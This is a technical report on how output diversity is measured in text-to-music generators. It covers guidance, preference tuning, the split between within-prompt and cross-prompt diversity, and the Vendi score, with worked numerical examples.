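# Measuring output diversity in text-to-music and audio generation models

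## How music generators are built, tuned and scored

A text-to-music model is a neural network that turns a written description, such as "upbeat workout music", into a recording. Text-to-audio models do the same for sound in general. Text-to-music generation became established in 2023. Systems now range from research models that make short instrumental clips to commercial services, such as Suno and Udio, that make whole songs with vocals.

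Developers mostly judge these models by how good the clips sound and how well they match their descriptions. A model can do well on both while its clips become more alike. In this report, diversity loss means a fall in the variety of a model's outputs, relative to either an earlier version of the model or human music. It is easy to miss because most of the usual scores apply to one clip at a time, and the training that raises those scores is a likely cause of the loss.

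### From prompt and seed to clip

Every generator combines the prompt with randomness from a seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The same prompt, seed and settings reproduce the same clip, and a new seed gives a different one. Some of that variation is desirable. Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) point out in *MusicRL* that "upbeat workout music" can describe a retro guitar solo as well as a techno-pop beat.

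There are two main kinds of music generator, and they use the random seed differently. The first kind builds a clip token by token, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. The standard example is MusicGen, introduced in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023). It relies on a codec, a separate network that compresses audio into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with four tokens, each taken from a table of 2,048 entries. Thirty seconds of music therefore take 6,000 tokens, which MusicGen produces in about 1,500 steps by predicting four at a time. For each token, it assigns a probability to every entry in the table and randomly samples one of the 250 most probable. The codec then turns the finished sequence back into sound. Each prediction depends on the tokens already drawn, so a different draw in the first second can change the rest of the clip.

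A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. MusicGen uses 1.0, while Cideron and colleagues chose 0.99 for their model after listening for a good balance of quality and diversity.

Diffusion models work on the whole clip at once. They usually operate on audio compressed into continuous numbers. In training, developers add random noise to real recordings and teach a network to predict that noise. To generate a clip, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, using the prompt to guide every prediction. The seed fixes the starting noise. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way, but deterministic samplers don't, so all the variation between their clips for one prompt comes from the starting noise.

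Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes the usual version, in which a network is trained to predict the direction $h-\varepsilon$ from any point on the straight line between a noise sample $\varepsilon$ and a compressed real clip $h$. Generation starts at noise and follows the predicted directions. Both methods turn a random starting point into a finished clip, so they can be treated alike when measuring diversity.

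### Classifier-free guidance

Left to themselves, generators follow prompts rather loosely. Most of them therefore use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for image models. During training the developers delete the prompt at random some of the time (20% of the time for MusicGen), so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

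$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction, and above 1 it moves the result beyond that prediction, further from the unprompted one. Papers define $w$ differently. Ho and Salimans write $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so their $w$ is one less than the $w$ used here.

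Token models apply the same formula to the scores from which they compute probabilities. MusicGen uses a guidance scale of 3.0. Suppose only two continuations are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% given the prompt. If both are equally likely without the prompt, guidance at this scale cubes each probability and rescales, which gives 77% and 23%. If the first is instead common in all music, with a probability of 80% without the prompt against 20% for the second, the formula gives 17% and 83%. Guidance favours continuations that the prompt makes more likely than they would otherwise be, even if they aren't the most likely ones given the prompt.

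Guidance tends to concentrate the sampler on fewer possibilities. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with a toy example of three clusters of points. As guidance grows stronger, each cluster moves away from the others and most of its mass shrinks into a smaller region. They describe the method as trading diversity for quality. A model can therefore lose variety without further training, so anyone comparing two models has to know the guidance scale of both.

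### Preference tuning

Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate recordings but gives it no direct signal about what listeners like. Preference tuning adds that signal afterwards. Of the 25 song generators first released in 2025 and 2026 that Modrzejewski and colleagues tabulate, 11 are reported to use preference tuning.

MusicRL was the first music generator that its developers tuned on human feedback at scale. Cideron and colleagues put an existing model, MusicLM, on a public website that returned two 20-second clips for each prompt and let the user award a trophy to one. That yielded 300,000 pairwise preferences. From these they trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a clip and returns a single number. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a gap in reward into a probability of being preferred:

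$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two clips have equal rewards, listeners are predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, while a gap of 0.4 means about a 60% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring clip. The reward model picked the user's favourite in 60% of held-out pairs. When members of the research team judged 156 of the comparisons themselves, they also agreed with the users only 60% of the time. Tastes in music differ, but the reward model gives each clip a single score.

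The next stage is reinforcement learning. The generator produces clips for a large set of captions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to better scores than expected. Unchecked, this process could carry the generator far from anything it learned from recordings, so the objective includes a penalty:

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

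Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the generator before tuning, and is unrelated to the reference sets of recordings described below. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{ref}})$ over clips from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly tuning penalizes this divergence.

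Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It needs only pairs, a preferred clip $x^+$ and a rejected clip $x^-$ for the same prompt, and it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls when the tuned model makes the preferred clip more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. Diffusion and flow models cannot easily compute the probability of a clip, so their version compares how accurately the tuned and the reference model predict the noise or direction for each clip of the pair.

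Preference pairs can be built from automatic scores instead of human judgments. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts and automatically scored them for match to the text, production quality and musical consistency. They kept pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three scores, and on at least one score by a margin larger than 95% of the observed margins. They then trained the generator on 90,000 of these pairs.

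### Why tuning can be expected to narrow the output

Reinforcement learning with the penalty has a known best solution. Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, give it in their survey of the field, along with the derivation of DPO from it:

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

The ideal tuned model is the old model with each clip reweighted by an exponential of its reward, which can turn a modest preference into a near-total one when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the untuned model answers the earlier workout prompt with guitar solos half the time and techno-pop the other half, and 60% of listeners prefer the techno. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. With $\beta=1$, the ideal tuned model returns techno 60% of the time, matching the listeners' preferences. With $\beta=0.5$ it does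 so 69% of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$, 98%. The 40% of listeners who prefer guitar then rarely get it, although nothing in the preference data marks guitar as wrong for the prompt.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in general form. It argues that the narrowing comes from the objective itself, so a better optimiser would only reproduce it more faithfully. It adds that if two kinds of clip earn the same reward, the ideal solution keeps them in the old model's proportions, however small $\beta$ is. The penalty can therefore preserve existing variety but not create more. For example, if techno earns the same reward as other genres, a model that produced it 90% of the time before tuning would still do so afterwards.

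*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves for language models that once the gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to $\beta$, the ideal solution puts nearly all its probability on the best one. No fixed penalty can therefore preserve diversity under every reward. The penalty did preserve some diversity in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), though it lowered training accuracy. Without the penalty, output diversity declined continuously.

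These arguments give a reason to expect diversity loss in tuned music models, but they don't show that it happens. They describe the ideal end point of tuning, and real tuning may stop well short of it; MusicRL's run on user preferences lasted 5,000 steps. Specialists also disagree. Herremans and Roy conclude that preference tuning improves quality while preserving diversity, whereas Modrzejewski and colleagues, including Herremans, warn in a later tutorial that it can reduce diversity. Settling the question requires measurements on actual generators, which are covered later in this report.

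### Embeddings and reference sets

To measure how alike clips are, researchers pass each one through an encoder, a trained audio network that outputs a list of numbers called an embedding. Comparing raw waveforms wouldn't work, because two performances of the same tune differ at almost every instant. Training aims to give similar clips embeddings that are close together. What counts as similar depends on how the encoder was trained, so the choice of encoder can change a generator's score.

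The most common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures whether they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose clip A has the embedding (3, 4), clip B has (4, 3) and clip C has (8, −6). For A and B, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and the lengths are both 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For A and C, the products are 24 and −24, so the similarity is 0. Doubling every number in an embedding doesn't change the similarity, because only direction matters. The scale runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

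Some encoders handle both text and audio and place a recording near its description. Cosine similarity between a prompt and a clip then measures how well the clip fits the prompt, and both MusicRL and MR-FlowDPO use such a score as a reward. Cosine similarity between two clips measures how alike they are, which, unlike fit to the prompt, bears directly on diversity.

Generated clips can differ greatly from one another without being music, as a thousand bursts of differently filtered noise might. Evaluators therefore compare them with a reference set, a collection of human-made recordings that shows where real music lies in the embedding space and how widely it spreads. A common choice is MusicCaps, about 5,500 ten-second clips with descriptions written by musicians. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that distances to a reference set are not comparable between papers that use different encoders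 or different sets. Herremans and Roy note that many current evaluation frameworks lean towards recent Western rock, pop and electronic music. Against a reference set with that bias, a generator that makes good gamelan music would score poorly.

### What a score for one clip cannot show

Most of the scores described so far rate one clip at a time, sometimes with its prompt, and evaluators average the results over many clips. Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *DRAGON* method for tuning music generators, distinguish such per-clip rewards from those that assign a value to a whole set of outputs.

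If a model answers the workout prompt with the same techno clip a thousand times, whatever the seed, and that clip scores 9 out of 10, the model's average score is 9. A second model that returns a thousand different clips, each scoring 9, has the same average. The median and the full histogram of scores can't distinguish the two models either, because every clip from both scores 9. If the second model's clips each scored 8.8 instead, the repetitive model would rank higher.

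Listening tests that compare one clip with another have the same weakness. Raters preferred the version of MusicRL tuned for text match and sound quality to the untuned model in 83% of the comparisons that had a winner. This is good evidence that the tuned model's clips are better, but the test didn't measure whether they differ from each other, since no rater had to compare two clips by the same model. Routine monitoring can also miss a loss of diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from language-model agents in which accuracy held at 0.86 to 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

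Scores for fit to the prompt offer partial protection against a lack of diversity. A model that returned the same clip for every prompt would score poorly, since no recording is both a solo cello and a techno track. But a model that returned one fixed, fitting clip for each prompt would score well, even though a user who repeated a prompt would hear the same clip again.

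## Diversity within one prompt and across prompts

A model that produces only one fixed clip for each prompt can still produce varied music across a set of prompts, because the prompts vary. Evaluators therefore need to record which prompt produced each clip. Within-prompt diversity is how much clips differ when the prompt stays the same and only the seed changes. Cross-prompt diversity is how much a model's typical output changes from one prompt to another. Pooled diversity is the spread of all clips together, regardless of prompt. If spread is measured as variance, average within-prompt diversity and cross-prompt diversity add up exactly to pooled diversity.

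### Average pairwise distance

The cosine distance between two clips is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Averaging it over all pairs of different clips gives the spread of a set:

$$\bar d = 1-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} z_i\cdot z_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of clips and $z_i$ is the embedding of clip $i$, scaled to length 1 so that cosine similarity equals the dot product. The three clips in the earlier example, with embeddings (3, 4), (4, 3) and (8, −6), have pairwise distances of 0.04, 1 and 0.72, which average 0.59.

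In *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*, Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2024) used this average to measure within-prompt diversity in music. They trained a generator to reproduce the effect of classifier-free guidance without the extra computation, and rewarded it for large distances between clips generated from the same prompt.

Two different sets of clips can have the same average pairwise distance. A large set made up of only two clips, repeated equally often and with embeddings at right angles to each other, has an average distance of about 0.5. So does a large set in which every clip is 0.5 away from every other. The Vendi score, covered in the next section, distinguishes these sets.

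### Splitting the pooled spread

Let $m_x$ be the average embedding of all the clips a model could make for prompt $x$. If $z$ and $z'$ are two clips generated independently for that prompt, the average of their dot product is the dot product of their averages, so their expected distance is

$$E[1 - z\cdot z'] = 1 - m_x\cdot m_x = 1-\|m_x\|^2$$

When all the clips point the same way, their average has length 1 and the spread is 0. Differences in direction make the clips partly cancel out, which shortens the average and increases the spread.

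The same argument works for two clips drawn from the whole pool. Their average embedding is $m = E_x[m_x]$, the mean over prompts, so the pooled spread is $1-\|m\|^2$. Adding and subtracting $E_x\|m_x\|^2$ gives the split:

$$\underbrace{1-\|m\|^2}_{\text{pooled}} \;=\; \underbrace{E_x\big[1-\|m_x\|^2\big]}_{\text{within-prompt}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_x\|m_x\|^2-\|m\|^2}_{\text{cross-prompt}}$$

The cross-prompt term equals $E_x\|m_x-m\|^2$, the average squared distance of the prompt means from the overall mean. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when every prompt has the same mean. Statisticians split variance into within-group and between-group parts in the same way. The identity requires embeddings of length 1, so evaluators have to rescale each embedding before averaging.

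In practice, $m_x$ must be estimated from the $n$ clips generated for each prompt. Putting the average of their embeddings into the formula shrinks the within-prompt estimate to $(n-1)/n$ of its proper value, because the calculation includes each clip's distance from itself, which is always zero. The error is about 6% with 16 clips and 50% with two. Most of the missing spread is added to the cross-prompt term, because averages of a few clips differ by chance even if the prompt has no effect. Averaging over distinct pairs of clips, as Cideron and colleagues do, removes the error. Each clip also needs its own seed, since the derivation assumes independent draws.

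### Two models with the same pooled spread

Suppose users send only two prompts, "solo piano" and "techno", equally often. Let $e_1=(1,0)$ be the embedding of a piano piece and $e_2=(0,1)$ the embedding of a techno track. Model A always returns the piano piece for the piano prompt and the techno track for the techno prompt. Model B returns one of the two at random, whatever the prompt.

For Model A, the prompt means are $e_1$ and $e_2$. Both have length 1, so the within-prompt spread is 0. The overall mean is (½, ½), whose squared length is ½, so the pooled spread is 0.5, all of it cross-prompt. For Model B, each prompt mean and the overall mean are (½, ½), so the within-prompt and pooled spreads are both 0.5 and the cross-prompt term is 0.

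Both models produce half piano and half techno. Any measure that discards the prompt labels, such as a pooled distance, a histogram of tempos or a comparison with a reference set, must give both models the same score because their pooled clips are identical. But the models have opposite faults, since Model A returns the same piano piece every time it is asked for piano, while Model B returns techno for half of the piano requests.

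Model C has neither fault. It answers the piano prompt with one of two piano pieces and the techno prompt with one of two techno tracks, chosen at random each time. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume all four are at right angles to each other, although two piano pieces would normally lie closer together.

| | Within-prompt | Cross-prompt | Pooled | Average distance between clips for different prompts |
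|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Model C follows the prompt as faithfully as Model A does, but its cross-prompt spread is only half as large. This is because dissimilar clips have a short mean vector, and short means have less room to differ from one another. The cross-prompt spread can't exceed one minus the within-prompt spread, so a model that gains variety within prompts and loses some cross-prompt spread hasn't necessarily become less responsive to prompts. The last column helps interpret such a change. With $K$ equally common prompts, the cross-prompt spread is $(1-1/K)$ times the gap between that column and the within-prompt spread.

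Pooled and within-prompt diversity can move in opposite directions in real models too. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of pictures from the same image generator, made with guidance scales of 1.5 and 4. The generator takes a class of object, such as a breed of dog, instead of a written prompt. With stronger guidance, pictures of the same class were visibly more alike, and the Vendi score within classes was lower with every encoder they used, but the Vendi score of the whole set was higher with almost every encoder. This fits the toy example of Ho and Salimans, in which guidance shrinks each cluster of points and pushes the clusters apart. Someone who looked only at the pooled score would conclude that guidance makes the generator more diverse. Conditional versions of the Vendi score, described in the next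 section, take the prompt into account.

### One clip per prompt, and the empty prompt

With a fixed number of clips, an evaluator can try many prompts once or fewer prompts repeatedly. In *MADLIBS*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) mostly tried many prompts once. They tested three music generators on large sets of prompts, built using several schemes for combining musical words, with one clip for each of the 10,000 prompts in a set. When no prompt repeats, every pair of clips comes from two different prompts, and with thousands of prompts the average distance between clips is practically the pooled spread.

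This design measures how wide a range of music a model produces over a list of prompts. It also allows a fair comparison with a captioned reference set, where each description usually has one recording. By this measure, all three generators' music was less varied than human music. But the design can't show whether a second clip from the same prompt would differ from the first, and distances alone can't distinguish Model A from Model B. A score for how well each clip matches its prompt would distinguish them, because Model B's clips fit their prompts only half the time. One of the schemes had only 64 possible prompts, so each came up about 156 times on average. Those clips would make it possible to measure diversity within prompts and across prompts separately.

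A pooled figure is easy to misread. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs from language models before and after reinforcement learning on human preferences. Per-input diversity is the average spread of the 16 outputs. Cross-input diversity, called pooled diversity here, is the spread of a set with one output from each input. Tuning reduced per-input diversity substantially. It reduced cross-input diversity less, and only on some measures. The researchers took the lower cross-input diversity to mean that tuned models write more similar text regardless of the input.

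That conclusion needs another step for cosine distance. Suppose tuning lowers the within-prompt spread from 0.5 to 0.3 and the pooled spread from 0.8 to 0.7. The cross-prompt spread, which is the pooled spread minus the within-prompt spread, has then risen from 0.3 to 0.4. The model's typical outputs for different prompts have moved further apart, and the pooled spread fell only because outputs for the same prompt became more similar. The cross-prompt spread grows whenever the pooled spread falls by less than the within-prompt spread.

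An evaluator can also leave the prompt empty and sample many times, as Keating and colleagues did with 10,000 clips per model. All the variation then comes from the seed, so the test measures within-prompt spread for the vaguest possible prompt and shows what the model makes by default. If most of the clips are mid-tempo tracks with piano and drums, users who don't specify instruments may well get piano and drums. The test does not measure how far text can move the model away from that default.

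Testing with an empty prompt also misses any narrowing that guidance causes. If a model treats an empty prompt as a deleted one, its prompted and unprompted predictions are identical, so the guidance scale has no effect. This may partly explain why Keating and colleagues found that MusicGen, run at its default settings, behaved differently with an empty prompt than with written ones. Preference tuning on written prompts could similarly change the outputs for those prompts more than the outputs for an empty one, so diverse outputs from the empty prompt don't rule out a loss of diversity on other prompts.

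### Hard cases

Prompts differ in how much they leave open. Cideron and colleagues give the example that a gentle bossa nova, a relaxed acoustic guitar or an ethereal electronic soundscape would all satisfy "A peaceful sunset on a beach". "Slow solo cello in D minor, unaccompanied" leaves much less open. A model with a within-prompt spread of 0.5 on vague prompts and 0.1 on detailed ones would average 0.3 on a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.14 if nine prompts in ten were detailed. Within-prompt figures therefore can't be compared across different lists of prompts. The average also doesn't show whether the spread suits each prompt. A second model with a spread of 0.3 on every prompt would have the same average on the balanced test, but its outputs would vary too little on the vague prompts and too much on the detailed ones.

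The choice of prompts may affect models' measured diversity more than it affects their ranking. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that a language model with low diversity on one task tends to have low diversity on all of them. However, some models trained with a reward for a particular skill were more diverse than the untuned model on tasks that used that skill.

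Within-prompt spread can also rise because a model has stopped following the prompt. Cideron and colleagues drew a line on their graphs at the average distance between the untuned model's clips for two different prompts, and called it an upper bound on within-prompt diversity. Such a bound exists because cross-prompt spread can't be negative, so by the identity, a model's clips for the same prompt can't on average be further apart than its clips for different prompts. But a model that reached its own bound would have no cross-prompt spread left, like Model B. Some of their tuned models moved towards the line. Their clips may have become more varied while still matching the prompt, or they may have matched it less closely, and only checking them against the text would show which.

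Artefacts are harder to deal with because they can raise or lower the measured spread. Suppose random glitches, different in every clip, account for 20% of the squared length of each embedding and are unrelated to the music. Two clips with identical music are then 0.2 apart, and two clips whose music alone would be 0.5 apart are 0.6 apart. If tuning removes the glitches, the measured spread falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and an improvement in sound quality looks like a loss of diversity. If instead every clip has the same background hiss, again 20% of the squared length, the hiss reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, so removing it would look like a gain in diversity.

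Training a model on a diversity score can produce spurious diversity. Cideron and colleagues noticed that models tuned to maximise their diversity score sometimes added excessive background drums, which they attributed to a bias in the encoder.

One remedy is to count diversity only among outputs that are good enough, as *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* does for language models. For music, the result would depend on how the evaluator treats clips that fail. Suppose half of one model's clips pass a quality check, and the average distance between those that pass is 0.5. For a second model, 90% pass and the average distance is 0.3. If the evaluator measures only the clips that pass, the first model scores higher, 0.5 to 0.3. If the evaluator averages over all pairs and counts any pair that includes a failure as zero, the second scores higher, 0.24 to 0.13. The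 first method suits a user who can quickly discard bad clips, and the second suits one who has to use whatever the model produces.

If a model answers a prompt with the same melody on flute, electric guitar and strings, an encoder that responds mainly to timbre will place the clips far apart, while one that responds mainly to melody will place them close together. Cideron and colleagues trained their encoder to place excerpts of the same recording near each other and excerpts of different recordings further apart. This favours whatever stays constant through a recording, such as the instruments and the production, over a melody that may change between verse and chorus. They also altered the pitch and tempo of training excerpts, which usually makes an encoder less sensitive to such changes. Their diversity score may therefore rise little when a model varies the key and tempo of its clips but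 keeps the same instruments. They acknowledge that a single measure may be insufficient, because musical diversity can lie in the voice, the key, the tempo or other elements.

None of the three kinds of diversity covers variation within one long piece. Many encoders process a few seconds at a time, and evaluators average the results into one embedding per clip. If every piece by a model moves from quiet piano to full orchestra, the averages may be nearly identical and the measured spread close to zero. A set of monotonous loops, each in a different style, would score much higher. Evaluators can separate variation within pieces from variation across them by treating the excerpts of a piece as they would the clips for a prompt, provided the encoder wasn't trained to ignore differences within a recording. Keating and colleagues used simpler measures, the variation in loudness over a track and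 the length of its longest silence. Track length affects these measures, and they generated 90 seconds of music with two of the models but only 30 with MusicGen, which left less time for the music to change.

### How much diversity is right

A model is over-dispersed when its answers to a prompt vary more than they should, so detecting over-dispersion requires a target level of variation. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, based their target on human answers to the same question. They divided the expected similarity between two independent answers from a model by the expected similarity between two human answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as people are. Above 1 it is too repetitive, and below 1 it is over-dispersed.

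They tested four language models. On opinion surveys, three of the four gave answers that were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of the programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too varied and two not varied enough. Further training on human answers moved the medians towards 1 from both sides. The same model can therefore be too uniform on one task and too varied on another.

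Their ratio can hide a lack of variety when it is computed from audio embeddings. It requires similarities between 0 and 1, so cosine similarities have to be rescaled by adding 1 and halving. The expected similarity is then one minus half the within-prompt spread. If human clips for a prompt had a spread of 0.4 and a model's clips had a spread of 0.2, the expected similarities would be 0.8 and 0.9, and the ratio would be 1.125. The model would look nearly calibrated with half the human variety, so comparing the spreads directly is clearer.

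A model can also match the diversity of human music without producing similar music. Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model whose distribution of answers is close enough to the human one must have about the right diversity, but the converse is false. If musicians answered the workout prompt with half guitar solos and half techno, a model that answered with half lullabies and half church organ could have exactly the same diversity. This is drift, a shift away from the reference set that doesn't necessarily make the clips more alike.

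For music, the larger obstacle is a lack of data. A survey question has many respondents and a programming problem has many human solutions, but captioned music collections are usually made by writing descriptions of existing recordings. They show how much music differs between descriptions, but hardly ever how much several musicians would differ on the same description. Setting a target for within-prompt diversity would require commissioning many pieces for each prompt.

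Most comparisons therefore use the untuned model as the baseline, although its clips may vary too much, especially if it follows prompts loosely. Suppose cellists given the D minor prompt would produce recordings 0.1 apart, while the untuned model's clips are 0.3 apart and the tuned model's are 0.15 apart. Tuning has halved the diversity, but it has also brought it much closer to that of the cellists' recordings.

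## The Vendi score as an effective number of distinct clips

The Vendi score expresses variety as a count, so unlike average pairwise distance, it can distinguish two clips repeated many times from a set in which every clip differs moderately from every other. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its effective number of species. A forest with ten species, one of which makes up nearly all the trees, has an effective number only slightly above one. Music clips don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi score uses the similarities between clips instead.

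### From similarities to a count

The Vendi score starts from a square table $K$ with one row and one column for each of the $n$ clips. Entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of clips $i$ and $j$, usually the cosine of their embeddings. Each clip has similarity 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries are all 1, and dividing the table by $n$ makes them add up to 1.

The next step is to find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$. With cosine similarity these have a concrete meaning. The embeddings, scaled to length 1, spread over a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average share of a clip's squared length that lies along one of them. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares in a habitat. Their Shannon entropy, the sum of $\lambda_i\log(1/\lambda_i)$, is 0 when a single direction holds everything and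 $\log n$ when all $n$ directions hold equal shares. Taking the exponential turns the entropy back into a count:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Zero eigenvalues contribute nothing. The score is 1 when all the clips have the same embedding and $n$ when every pair has a similarity of 0. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a score of $v$ means the set is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar items.

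The three clips from the earlier examples, with similarities of 0.96, 0 and 0.28, give a table $K$ with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0. Dividing these by 3 gives ⅔, ⅓ and 0, which produce a score of 1.89. Two exact duplicates and an unrelated third clip would have the same score.

If four clips form two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs are completely dissimilar, the eigenvalues of $K/4$ are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is exactly 2. Friedman and Dieng prove that merging identical items and adding up their weights leaves the score unchanged, so fifty copies of each distinct clip would also score 2.

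Real clips usually fall between identical and unrelated. If every pair has the same cosine similarity $s$, one eigenvalue is $(1+(n-1)s)/n$ and the other $n-1$ are each $(1-s)/n$. For ten clips with $s = 0.9$, one eigenvalue is 0.91 and the other nine are 0.01 each.

| Cosine of every pair | 10 clips | 100 clips | 1,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 | 5.35 | 19.4 | 63.0 |

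The score rises along each row even though the clips are just as similar. A larger sample spreads the same small remainder over more directions, which raises the entropy. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size that were embedded with the same encoder.

Even with equal sample sizes, the ranking of two models can depend on the size chosen. For example, one model might repeat three unrelated clips in equal numbers, while another never repeats a clip but produces clips that all have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other. With 12 clips from each, the first model scores 3 and the second 2.5. With 120 clips from each, the first still scores 3, but the second scores 4.2 and ranks higher.

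### Orders, and what each one emphasises

The ordinary score weights each kind of clip by how common it is, so rare kinds hardly affect it. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, turned this weighting into a setting, the order $q$:

$$\mathrm{VS}_q=\Big(\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The sum runs over the non-zero eigenvalues. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary score. At order 0, it counts the non-zero eigenvalues, however small they are. At order 2, it equals one divided by the average squared entry of $K$, so it can be computed without finding the eigenvalues. Some papers call this version RKE, for Rényi kernel entropy. At infinite order, it equals one divided by the largest eigenvalue, so it depends only on the most common kind of clip. For any given set, the score never rises as $q$ increases.

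The table shows the Vendi score at six orders for two sets of 100 clips. The first set has 97 copies of one techno track and three clips unrelated to it or to each other. In the second, every pair of clips has a cosine similarity of 0.9.

| Order | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 copies and 3 unrelated clips | 4 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| All cosines 0.9 | 100 | 78.3 | 16.6 | 2.18 | 1.23 | 1.11 |

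Pasarkar and Dieng recommend infinite order for detecting duplicates and orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because low orders are sensitive to rare items. The first row supports using low orders for diversity. The three unusual clips barely affect the score at order 1, whereas the score at order 0.1 is 3.25 out of a possible 4.

A low order can also overstate the diversity of similar clips. In the second row, a hundred closely similar clips score 78 at order 0.1. Two generated recordings almost never have exactly the same embedding, so a low order magnifies background hiss and small production differences along with rare genres. A low order therefore suits sets of clearly distinct types better than raw audio.

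The case for infinite order is also limited. Pasarkar and Dieng found that the infinite-order score correlates strongly with a measure of memorisation, the copying of training examples. But Stein and colleagues, who proposed that version of the measure, found that the measure didn't correlate well with the share of copied images they could identify directly. Infinite order can show that a generator repeats its own outputs, which is a different fault from copying its training data.

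### Where it disagrees with average distance

A set of 100 clips made up of two unrelated tracks, each repeated 50 times, has a Vendi score of 2, while a set of 100 clips in which every pair is 0.5 apart scores 19.4. The average pairwise distance is slightly higher for the two-track set, at 0.505 compared with 0.5.

Average distance also rises more slowly as variety grows. Large sets made of equal numbers of copies of two, four and eight unrelated tracks have average distances of about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while their Vendi scores are 2, 4 and 8. Losing half the distinct tracks always halves the Vendi score, but it lowers average distance less when the set starts with more of them.

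A subtler difference concerns attributes that occur together. Friedman and Dieng use a toy similarity of 1 for items that share two attributes, 0.5 for items that share one and 0 for items that share neither. In musical terms, let the attributes be instrument and genre:

- Two piano ballads and two guitar rock tracks have an average distance of ⅔ and a Vendi score of 2.
- A piano ballad, a guitar ballad, a piano rock track and a guitar rock track also have an average distance of ⅔, but their Vendi score is 2.83.

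In the first set, the instrument determines the genre. The second set uses the same two instruments and two genres in every combination, and only the Vendi score distinguishes the two sets.

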